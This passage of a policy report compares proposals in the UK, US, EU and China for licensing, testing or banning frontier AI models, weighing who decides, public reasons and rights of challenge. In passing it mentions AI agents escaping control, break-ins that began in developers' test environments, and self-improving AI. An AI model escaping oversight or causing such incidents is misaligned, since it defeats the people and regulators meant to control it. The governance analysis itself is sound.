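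ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences, which AISI would grant:

- A developer would need a training licence for any model whose training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Applicants would have to submit plans for reducing the risks, including a way to shut the system down.
- Cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second would need a compute licence. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
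- Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need an application licence, which they would get automatically unless they had significantly increased the model's capabilities.

Under the first two thresholds, the compute licence would cover many data centres too small to train a frontier model in any practical time. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach the licence's threshold of 10¹⁷ operations per second. A data centre running at that speed would take just over three years to reach 10²⁵ operations, and a developer would need about 13 times as much computing power to finish in 90 days. A low threshold makes it harder for a developer to avoid the licence by splitting its training among several small centres, but the regulator might spend much of its time on university computing clusters.

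Before an application licence can be approved automatically, someone must decide whether the change in capability is significant, and ControlAI does not specify who. Leaving that decision to the developer would repeat the mistake US regulators made when they relied on Boeing to judge the significance of changes to MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to back up their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. The regulator could pause risky training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks could not be controlled. A material change in a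 system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

This comes close to licensing, and it covers the testing stage, when the July incidents occurred. But a power to "delay or prohibit" deployment suggests that a developer could go ahead unless the regulator objected. The eventual Bill could make this a true licensing scheme by adding a rule that nobody may deploy a high-risk system until the regulator has accepted its safety assessment. The government normally replies to select committees within two months, so its response is due in January 2027.

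### Powers to inspect, stop or ban

The other proposals do not involve licences. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, is mainly about everyday uses of AI, such as profiling prisoners, flagging workers for disciplinary action and scanning faces in public places. The committee of MPs and peers wants duties that become stricter as the risk rises, and a ban on some uses. A single independent body would oversee AI companies and, ITPro reports, could set codes of practice, require transparency and impose sanctions. ITPro does not list approving individual models among the body's powers. The government's response was due in mid-November.

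Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill is older and more limited. It would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps between them and accredit independent auditors. AI businesses would have to let these auditors audit them. The Lords passed the first version in May 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the general election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, and it lapsed again when the session ended in 2026. He opened a short Lords debate on AI in June 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records one speaker's complaint that ministers were legislating across sectors on cybersecurity but had hesitated to do the same for AI safety.

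The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban the most dangerous systems outright. ControlAI drafted it, and Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced it in September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly helped develop such a system in the UK could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

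The draft also bans some steps that might lead to superintelligence, including research in which AI systems, acting with material autonomy, do a substantial part of the work of improving AI. Frontier developers are already moving in that direction, so the ban could affect them well before anyone built a superintelligence. They could not apply for permission to do this research, however good their safeguards. The Bill remains a private member's bill, and few of those become law without government support.

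On 19 October 2026, ministers tabled the government's own measure, a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and secondary legislation and consultation will follow.

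Accounts of the clause's reach differ. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. The Bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier because an energy company used its model. Miller's *Cyber security*, written after MPs had debated the Bill, describes a much narrower power, to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her. Even on Smith's reading, no company would need approval before releasing a model.

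MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Bill is due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

Parliamentarians have also tried to add emergency shutdown powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In May 2026 Sobel, with support from 11 MPs, proposed letting ministers switch off data centres or AI systems that threatened a catastrophe. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* describes these as "last-resort" powers. The government later rejected a shutdown amendment from Lord Clement-Jones in the Lords.

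### Who would decide

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants ministers to set the limits of acceptable risk and the regulator to enforce them. ControlAI would give both tasks to an AI Security Board, supported by a scientific advisory group. The board would define the thresholds for licences and could order a model to be shut down. If the board set a threshold too high and a licensed model then caused a disaster, voters could not remove its members, and ministers could reasonably say that they had not chosen the threshold.

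ControlAI calls its proposed regulator independent but would place it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which no longer exists. It does not say who would appoint the board, how long members would serve or who could dismiss them. Neither ControlAI's plan nor the summary of either committee's report reserves a seat for a lay member. The omission is strange in the human rights committee's case, because its concerns include discrimination and privacy, on which people without technical training have much to contribute.

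Sobel told the press that the single regulator proposed by the human rights committee should "set policy" as well as enforce it (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). The two parliamentary committees therefore seem to disagree about who should decide which risks to accept, the most political decision in the scheme. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would leave it to a minister, which is better because ministers have to defend in Parliament the risks they accept on the public's behalf.

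The superintelligence bill gives nearly every decision to the Home Secretary. A public authority could handle enforcement, but the Home Secretary would remain responsible for it. This would make accountability clearer than if three bodies shared the job. But one politician, perhaps weeks from an election, would decide whether an AI system was approaching a dangerous level of capability. Most of the detailed rules would also become law unless either House voted against them, so Parliament might never debate them.

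### Reasons and public reporting

The superintelligence bill proposes a ban rather than a licensing scheme, but it has the most detailed rules on giving reasons. Before making rules on how developers must limit dangerous AI capabilities, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament a written assessment. The assessment would set out the threats, how each precaution reduces them, why the precautions are sufficient together, and why they go no further than necessary. The Home Secretary would have to review it at least every six months. A licensing statute could use almost the same format for its safety criteria.

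Individual orders would get much less explanation. An emergency direction could last six months, and the company would learn the grounds and the evidence at the start. Parliament would receive a statement of reasons only if the Home Secretary renewed the direction. A suspension notice would also tell the company the grounds, but the draft does not limit how long a suspension could last or require anyone to publish the notice.

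The draft allows the most secrecy about tests. Inspectors could stop a company from watching them test its model or keeping the detailed results, and the Home Secretary could release only general conclusions. This is meant to prevent a developer from learning the questions and training its next model to pass. But a company told that its model had failed would struggle to show that the inspectors had made a mistake. The security-cleared reviewers described earlier for Ferrant's licence could check such tests without revealing them to the developer.

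ControlAI's licensing plan does not mention published reasons, a register of licences or an annual report. SCL reports that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence. That is a good principle, but the regulator would also need a duty to explain how it applied the limits to each model. The human rights committee's transparency demands are mainly about telling people when organisations use AI to make decisions about them, which would not help anyone judge the regulator.

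The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill requires regulated organisations to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Both go to the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre, and some providers must also warn affected customers. In February 2026 a minister resisted adding AI to these reports, saying it would give "undue priority" to one source of risk (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*). The government tabled its AI clause eight months later, apparently having changed its mind because of the July incidents.

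The ITPro article *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who warned in October that reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, as the victims, not to AI companies. Miller adds that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. He runs a business that monitors AI agents and would gain from stricter rules, but he is right that near misses matter. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to make reporting them compulsory.

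### Who could challenge a decision

Sobel's shutdown amendment has the clearest right of challenge. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, the government would have to give a data centre as much notice as possible so that its operator could go to the High Court. In an emergency, that notice might be a few minutes. A right to a hearing within days of the shutdown would be more useful and would not delay it.

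The superintelligence bill provides no appeal against a suspension notice or an emergency direction. A company could still ask a court to review whether the Home Secretary had acted lawfully, and anyone accused of a crime could defend themselves at trial. ControlAI's licensing plan has no appeals either, so Ferrant would lack the appeal rights that a fertility clinic has. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says people are entitled to know about the "right of challenge", but SCL's account of the recommendations does not name a tribunal or explain who could bring a challenge.

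None of the proposals gives the people exposed to a model a way to contest a decision to allow it. The human rights committee's proposal comes closest, because the regulator it proposes would receive concerns about AI from anyone, and the committee wants people harmed by AI to have an effective remedy. But that remedy would come after the harm, and would not give people a right to argue that the regulator should have stopped the release.

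| Proposal | Main powers | Who decides | Reasons and reporting | Right of challenge | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's licensing plan | Licences for training, computing and applications | An AI Security Board at AISI | None mentioned | None mentioned | Campaign proposal |
| *Guardrails for growth* | Safety assessment before deployment; power to pause, prohibit or suspend | Ministers set limits, a separate regulator enforces them | Compulsory incident reports; evidence for the limits made known | Called for in principle | Awaiting the government's reply |
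| Human rights committee | Duties graded by risk, sanctions, some bans | A single independent regulator | Disclosure of when organisations use AI | Remedies for people AI has harmed | Reply was due in mid-November |
| Lord Holmes's Bill | Coordination of regulators, independent audits | An AI Authority | Public engagement | None against approvals, since there are none | Lapsed |
| Superintelligence bill | Criminal ban, inspection, suspension | The Home Secretary | Statements to Parliament; test results mostly secret | Court review only | Introduced in September |
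| Government's cyber clause | Inquiry into AI incidents, possibly inspection and testing | Ministers | Details to follow in secondary legislation | None reported | Back in the Lords on 7 December |

### Whether AISI should test, license or do both

ControlAI proposes building the regulator from AISI, which already has the staff and equipment. It notes in its plan that the government had promised to make the institute a statutory body. Lord Tarassenko tabled three cyber bill amendments on statutory powers for AISI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee prefers to keep AISI as a centre of expertise and set up a separate regulator.

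The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, also favours a separate technical body. Its paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, written when the government was still drafting an AI bill, points out that many existing regulators lack resources, powers and technical knowledge of AI. A central group of specialists could help all of them, whereas a licensing authority for frontier models would have to concentrate on its own licence applications.

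Separating testing from licensing would also keep developers talking to AISI. Suppose one of Ferrant's engineers notices something odd in a model two weeks before its release. If AISI only tests models, she can ring for help, but if the person who answers will also decide on Ferrant's licence, the company's lawyers will want to approve the call first. A duty to report incidents would not fully replace such conversations, because the engineer may not yet know whether she has found an incident.

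An AISI that designed the tests, ran them and granted the licence would also have to investigate its own work if the model later escaped. A separate regulator could assess whether the tests had been good enough and would have no reason to defend them.

The main argument for combining the jobs is that two public bodies would compete for the same few specialists, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that the government cannot manage AI safety without the right skills. A regulator without its own engineers might also accept whatever AISI told it, as the FAA accepted too much from Boeing. And if AISI's testing remained voluntary, a developer could deny the regulator evidence by refusing to be tested.

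Parliament could solve the last problem fairly simply by giving AISI a legal right to test high-risk models but no say over licences. AISI would publish a finding on each model, with secret details in an unpublished annex, and the regulator would have to explain any decision that departed from it. The regulator would need perhaps 20 or 30 engineers of its own, enough to question AISI's methods but not to repeat all its tests. The public could then see whether a bad approval came from a weak test or from a decision to ignore a good one, which would be very hard to discover if one organisation did both the testing and the licensing.

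### The government's case and the opponents of licensing

Ministers have long argued that the UK should regulate AI where people use it. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote in April 2026 that because AI has so many applications, regulators should oversee "the vast majority" of systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). This makes sense for a chatbot that gives medical advice, since a medicines regulator knows more about patients than an AI regulator would. It works badly when criminals use a model, because no regulator supervises that use, and it could not have prevented the July break-ins, which began in a developer's own tests. Narayan's wording allows for exceptions, and frontier models are the obvious candidates.

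The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a different reason in December. He argued that no single country can legislate the risks away, because most frontier development happens in the United States and, some time later, in China. He also feared that the UK would lose access to companies' models if it forced the companies to submit to tests. He said that having rules with "no one to regulate" is as bad as having all the companies and no rules (Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

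The point about foreign developers is serious, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts that most of them are beyond British jurisdiction. But a voluntary system doesn't guarantee access either, as AISI found in September when the White House asked developers to withhold new models. Whether companies would leave the UK also depends on what the law required. A two-week test before release is a much smaller burden than a year-long application, but Reynolds doesn't distinguish between them.

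Smith cites figures on this risk from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which show that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The UK had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have other causes. If the whole difference between the UK and the EU came from the EU's stricter rules, those rules affected about four releases in every hundred. A British licence might well cause more delay than that, which would harm British companies when they needed the newest models to find flaws in their software. But a useful model held up by paperwork and a dangerous one that a regulator was right to stop count equally in these figures.

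At the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI was approaching a point where it could improve itself without human direction, and promised to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One of its four aims is to let independent experts check how developers manage risk (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). For now, Burnham is offering companies AISI's help with such checks, but they can decline it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wants an international agreement but insists that negotiations must not delay safeguards at home. Developers could easily release several generations of models while the G20 negotiates.

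The government opposed the shutdown amendment, arguing that the UK cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking a model at home would not stop people from building or misusing it elsewhere. In the TechRadar article, an executive at a data company adds that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so a crude shutdown could do more damage than the original fault. Both objections apply less to licensing. A licence condition requiring Ferrant to be able to cut off a single model or customer would make a later intervention much more precise.

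Dean Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI plan, opposes licensing but also rejects leaving the companies alone. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he doubts that one body could understand all the risks of a general-purpose technology. A British statute could reduce this problem by limiting the licensing body to a short list of grave hazards, such as help with biological weapons or escape from human control, and leaving discrimination and bad medical advice to other regulators.

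Ball also objects that a licensing body would hold too much power over a fundamental technology, and that both the AI industry and its enemies would put pressure on it. He would rather have private organisations do much of the work of verifying safety claims. They could do some of it, but developers would probably pay them, and no minister or court would have to answer for their mistakes. His worry about concentrated power is a good reason to reject ControlAI's licensing plan as it stands, with an unnamed board, no published reasons and no appeal. It is an even better reason to reject the superintelligence bill, under which the Home Secretary alone could stop a company's work for six months before giving Parliament any explanation.

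## Proposals for licensing frontier AI outside the UK

American politicians have proposed a federal licence for advanced AI since 2023, but Congress has not created one. Most of the newer bills rely on compulsory tests, audits or emergency powers instead. The EU supervises frontier models without approving them first. China requires approval for many AI services offered to the public, and it publishes a list of approved services but not its reasons.

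### Two early American plans

According to Inside Privacy (2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for AI legislation on 8 September 2023. The short text from Blumenthal's office would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents.

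All four conditions concern a company's conduct rather than its test results. The framework let the licensing body audit applicants but did not specify whether it could refuse a licence to a company whose model had done badly in tests.

The senators were more specific about public reporting. They wanted a public database of models and significant incidents involving them, access to data for independent researchers, and strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff. But they did not say who would sit on the body, who would appoint its members or whether the members would have to give reasons for their decisions. People harmed by a model could have sued its developer, but the framework gave them no way to contest the licence.

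In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the following month. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to assess their own models and withhold any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage, but they would not have needed permission to release a model. The state's Attorney General could have sued developers for violations. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or about $10 million for a model just over the threshold.

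SB 1047 would also have created a Board of Frontier Models with nine members:

- five chosen by the Governor and confirmed by the state Senate, namely one person from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure;
- two academics with expertise in AI, chosen by the Speaker of the Assembly;
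- two people chosen by the Senate Rules Committee, with no stated qualifications.

Only the last two seats were clearly open to lay people, and neither was reserved for them. The bill barred members from taking instructions from anyone, but it let whoever had appointed them dismiss them at any time. A Governor who appointed five of the nine members could therefore have pressured a majority.

The board would have approved the yearly regulations and guidance that a state agency wrote, including the computing threshold and the rules for auditors, but it would not have considered individual models. A resident could have asked the board why the threshold was 10²⁶ operations, but no public body would have had to explain why a particular model was on sale. Developers would have had to publish their safety protocols and audit reports. They would have made the redactions themselves, although the Attorney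 General could have asked for the full versions.

Newsom acknowledged the risks when he vetoed the bill, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes his call for an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". That was a fair request in 2024, when most evidence on severe harm was still speculative, but the break-ins of July 2026 are the kind of evidence he wanted.

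### Compulsory tests without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Department of Energy would have to start a testing programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Those that did not comply would face steep daily fines.

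The programme resembles licensing in that a developer could not deploy its model without complying, though Biometric Update describes a duty to take part in the tests, not to pass them. Hawley said the aim was to better inform Congress and the public about the risks. The department would also draw up a plan for permanent oversight. Some of the tests would be classified, so people outside government might learn that officials had examined a model but not what they had found.

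Under the bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This keeps a political choice with elected politicians. It could also leave an outdated definition in force for years, since Congress rarely moves as fast as AI developers.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar weakness in a framework from June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If CAISI had enough staff to test eight models a year and received 20, the other 12 would be lawfully released untested. CAISI could at least publish the names of the models it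 had not finished testing, so that customers did not mistake a missed deadline for a satisfactory evaluation.

ControlAI's American plan is a licensing scheme with the same three licences as its British one, but it gives more detail about who would make the decisions. The agency would be independent and outside the Department of Commerce. It would have several commissioners, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, who would serve staggered terms and be split roughly equally between the two parties.

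After *Trump v. Slaughter*, however, a President could probably dismiss the commissioners from the other party, and the plan has no rule to stop the remaining commissioners from acting without them. The plan includes the same expert AI Security Board as the British plan, but does not specify whether the commissioners could overrule it. If the two bodies disagreed about shutting down Ferrant's model, Ferrant would not know which to obey. Like the British plan, it does not provide for lay members, published reasons or appeals, and it would fund the agency through industry fees, following the FDA's example.

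### Amodei's outline

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, moved towards prior approval in two steps during 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency laws were no longer enough and that governments should treat frontier models more like aircraft. A government agency or an authorised private organisation would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those risks, and the law would have to protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Limiting the government's grounds in this way partly addresses Ball's objection to a single regulator.

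Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause but goes further than the June essay. The outline has five parts:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they trained a new frontier model or began using one internally, and would report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
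4. A much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before its developer used it to improve later models.
5. The law would control the pace of development, preferably by stopping models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The government could block training and internal use as well as release, according to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026). This matters because the July break-ins began inside developers' own test environments. The waiting period is the closest of the five principles to a licence, because the developer could not proceed until it ended and an authorised body could extend it considerably. But if that body did nothing, the wait would end and the developer could proceed. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής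 της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). That is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law.

Accounts of the outline do not name the authorised body or describe its members. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but asks who would audit the risk assessments and who would decide whether they were good enough. Protection from favouritism depends on the answers. If a President who disliked Ferrant's owners blocked its model but let a rival release one with the same test results, published reasons would expose the unequal treatment and an appeal could correct it.

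Others want a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed outlawing AI "too powerful for humans to control". Such AI could not be licensed under a ban, but somebody would still have to decide which models were too powerful to control.

US politics may soon be more favourable to legislation. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Democrats would need Republican votes to do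 it.

### Disclosure and audit instead of approval

California replaced SB 1047 with a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish transparency reports and a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Violations can lead to civil penalties. The law does not require an official to approve models, and it does not create a board. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General update the law's definitions, but the Future of Privacy Forum explains that the final version leaves this to the legislature, on the advice of the Department of Technology.

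SB 53 mostly holds companies to promises they have written themselves. If Ferrant stopped its escape tests after two months, California could penalise it for breaking a promise to test monthly, but not if it had promised only one test a year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and takes this as a sign that companies may give the law one document and work from another. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary of incidents, so readers will not learn which companies had them. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

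New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, has similar disclosure rules. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that will oversee large developers and report every year, but cannot block a model's release. The office is an improvement because somebody will have the job of reading what the companies publish and noticing what is missing.

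The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on auditors instead of disclosure. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company is to have technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from both. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the one-page document "morally binding".

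In Bovens's terms, the board committee is a forum because it can question managers, judge their answers and fire them, but it belongs to the company. If an auditor found that a quarter of the monitor's warnings had gone unread at Ferrant, it would tell the directors, and the accord would not require them to tell anyone else. Publishing a short opinion from the auditor, like the one in a listed company's accounts, would be a cheap way to inform the public.

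Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Trump has also considered a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but Hindustan Times found no details of who would sit on it or how it would work.

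### The EU's AI Office and scientific panel

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bills. The developer of such a model does not need permission to release it, but must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

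The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers are strong, but a recall would do little about model weights that have already been published. The Commission also promotes the European AI industry, so the AI Office is less independent than a separate regulator would be.

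The Commission selects a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers, to advise the AI Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which may lead to an investigation. The panel cannot stop a model, and it does not give the public a vote because its members are specialists. Its alerts could still make inaction harder to defend, especially if the Commission published each one with its response.

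The European Commission must publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk, and the EU treaties require it to give reasons for formal decisions. But a model can stay on the market without a formal decision, so the Commission need not explain why it took no action against one. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers send the AI Office a safety report before release and publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

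Developers can contest the Commission's decisions in the EU courts and ask it to reconsider whether a model poses systemic risk. Companies that build products on a model have a right to complain to the AI Office about its developer. Other people can complain to national authorities, which have much less power over the models.

### China's list of accepted services

China's rules are the closest to frontier AI licensing now in force. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if its public service could influence opinion or mobilise people. Although Chinese law calls this step a filing, in practice it works much like a licence, because officials test the service and can keep it off the market until they are satisfied. The rules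 do not cover models that a company trains and uses only internally.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is both the national internet regulator and an office of the Communist Party, makes the final decision after its provincial offices have examined the application. It has no seats for lay members or publicly named outside experts.

China's criteria are public and precise. A technical document from 2024 tells companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model must answer acceptably at least 90% of the time on a sample of at least 1,000 of these questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The 5% limit discourages companies from making the model refuse everything. The British government has not set pass marks this clear for any frontier risk. But many of China's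 criteria concern political content, including statements that contradict "core socialist values", and a model that met every criterion could still be good at hacking.

The CAC publishes the name of each service it accepts, along with the company, its province, a filing number and the date. The list had 346 entries by the end of March 2025 and has grown since. Users can check whether a chatbot is on the list, but the entries contain no test results or reasons, and the CAC publishes no list of refusals. Readers therefore cannot tell how strict the CAC is.

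Users can report a service that breaks the rules. Companies may be able to use China's general system of administrative appeals, but the Measures do not create a separate appeal, and they give the public no procedure for contesting an acceptance. The CAC answers to the Party's leaders, who can question and remove its officials, but it does not have to explain itself to the people who use the services. A UK system with only compulsory approval and a public register would be roughly what China already has.

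### Private regulators and whom they answer to

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments license regulators instead of AI companies. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who was then also working with OpenAI, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules, while industry bodies lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk people should bear. The government would set the outcome it wants, such as a low accident rate, and license private regulators to compete to achieve it. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators.

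The main attraction is that private regulators would have a reason to invent better methods. One supervising banks, for example, might build software to sample their transactions continuously. A regulator could also obtain licences in several countries and apply much the same checks in each, which governments have found hard to arrange by treaty.

The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July 2026, would apply a similar idea to frontier AI. Its duties grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The opinion newsletter amuse reports in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* that large developers would publish a safety framework and have a yearly audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion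 and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their framework was adequate to keep catastrophic risk acceptable.

A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would answer first to the Department of Commerce, which would grant its licence and could revoke it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review the market for verifiers every year and check their independence. But the verifier would also depend on the developer that hired it. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If three verifiers shared five clients, at least one of them would have a single client and would go out of business if that client left. The government could remove much of this dependence by assigning verifiers to developers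 and paying them from a levy, but this would also remove much of the competition between verifiers.

Revoking a licence after bad results works well only if bad results are fairly common. A regulator of bank fraud has thousands of cases a year to learn from. But suppose one verifier's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a better verifier's clients have a 0.1% chance. Over ten years the first has a 90% chance of a clean record and the second a 99% chance, so the government could easily renew both licences without noticing the tenfold difference in risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, praises the power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field", but with catastrophic risks that may be too late. Commerce would need to check the verifiers' methods directly, for instance by hiding a known fault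 in a test model and seeing which verifiers find it.

The bill also seems to give verifiers more discretion than Hadfield and Clark intended, since they want elected governments to define the outcome. Fathom describes the bill's single public standard as "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", which leaves a private company to decide what is adequate. As with ControlAI's expert board, no elected politician would have to answer for that choice.

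A US bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it created an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The company could ask for an administrative review, though courts would have limited power over provisional orders. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act earlier, while a gap in a company's safeguards is still easy to close.

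Several rival bills would put officials more directly in charge. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that senators were negotiating a draft that would let the government block models, legally require developers to take reasonable precautions (a duty of care), and override state AI laws. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems.

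In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) wrote in September that Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach the House floor in December. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Whether licensing protects incumbents

Opponents of licensing often argue that it would protect the companies already at the frontier. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". amuse makes the argument in more detail and worries most about a shortage of assessors. If only three firms could inspect models and each inspection took nine months, a new company might run out of money while waiting, even though no law had banned it.

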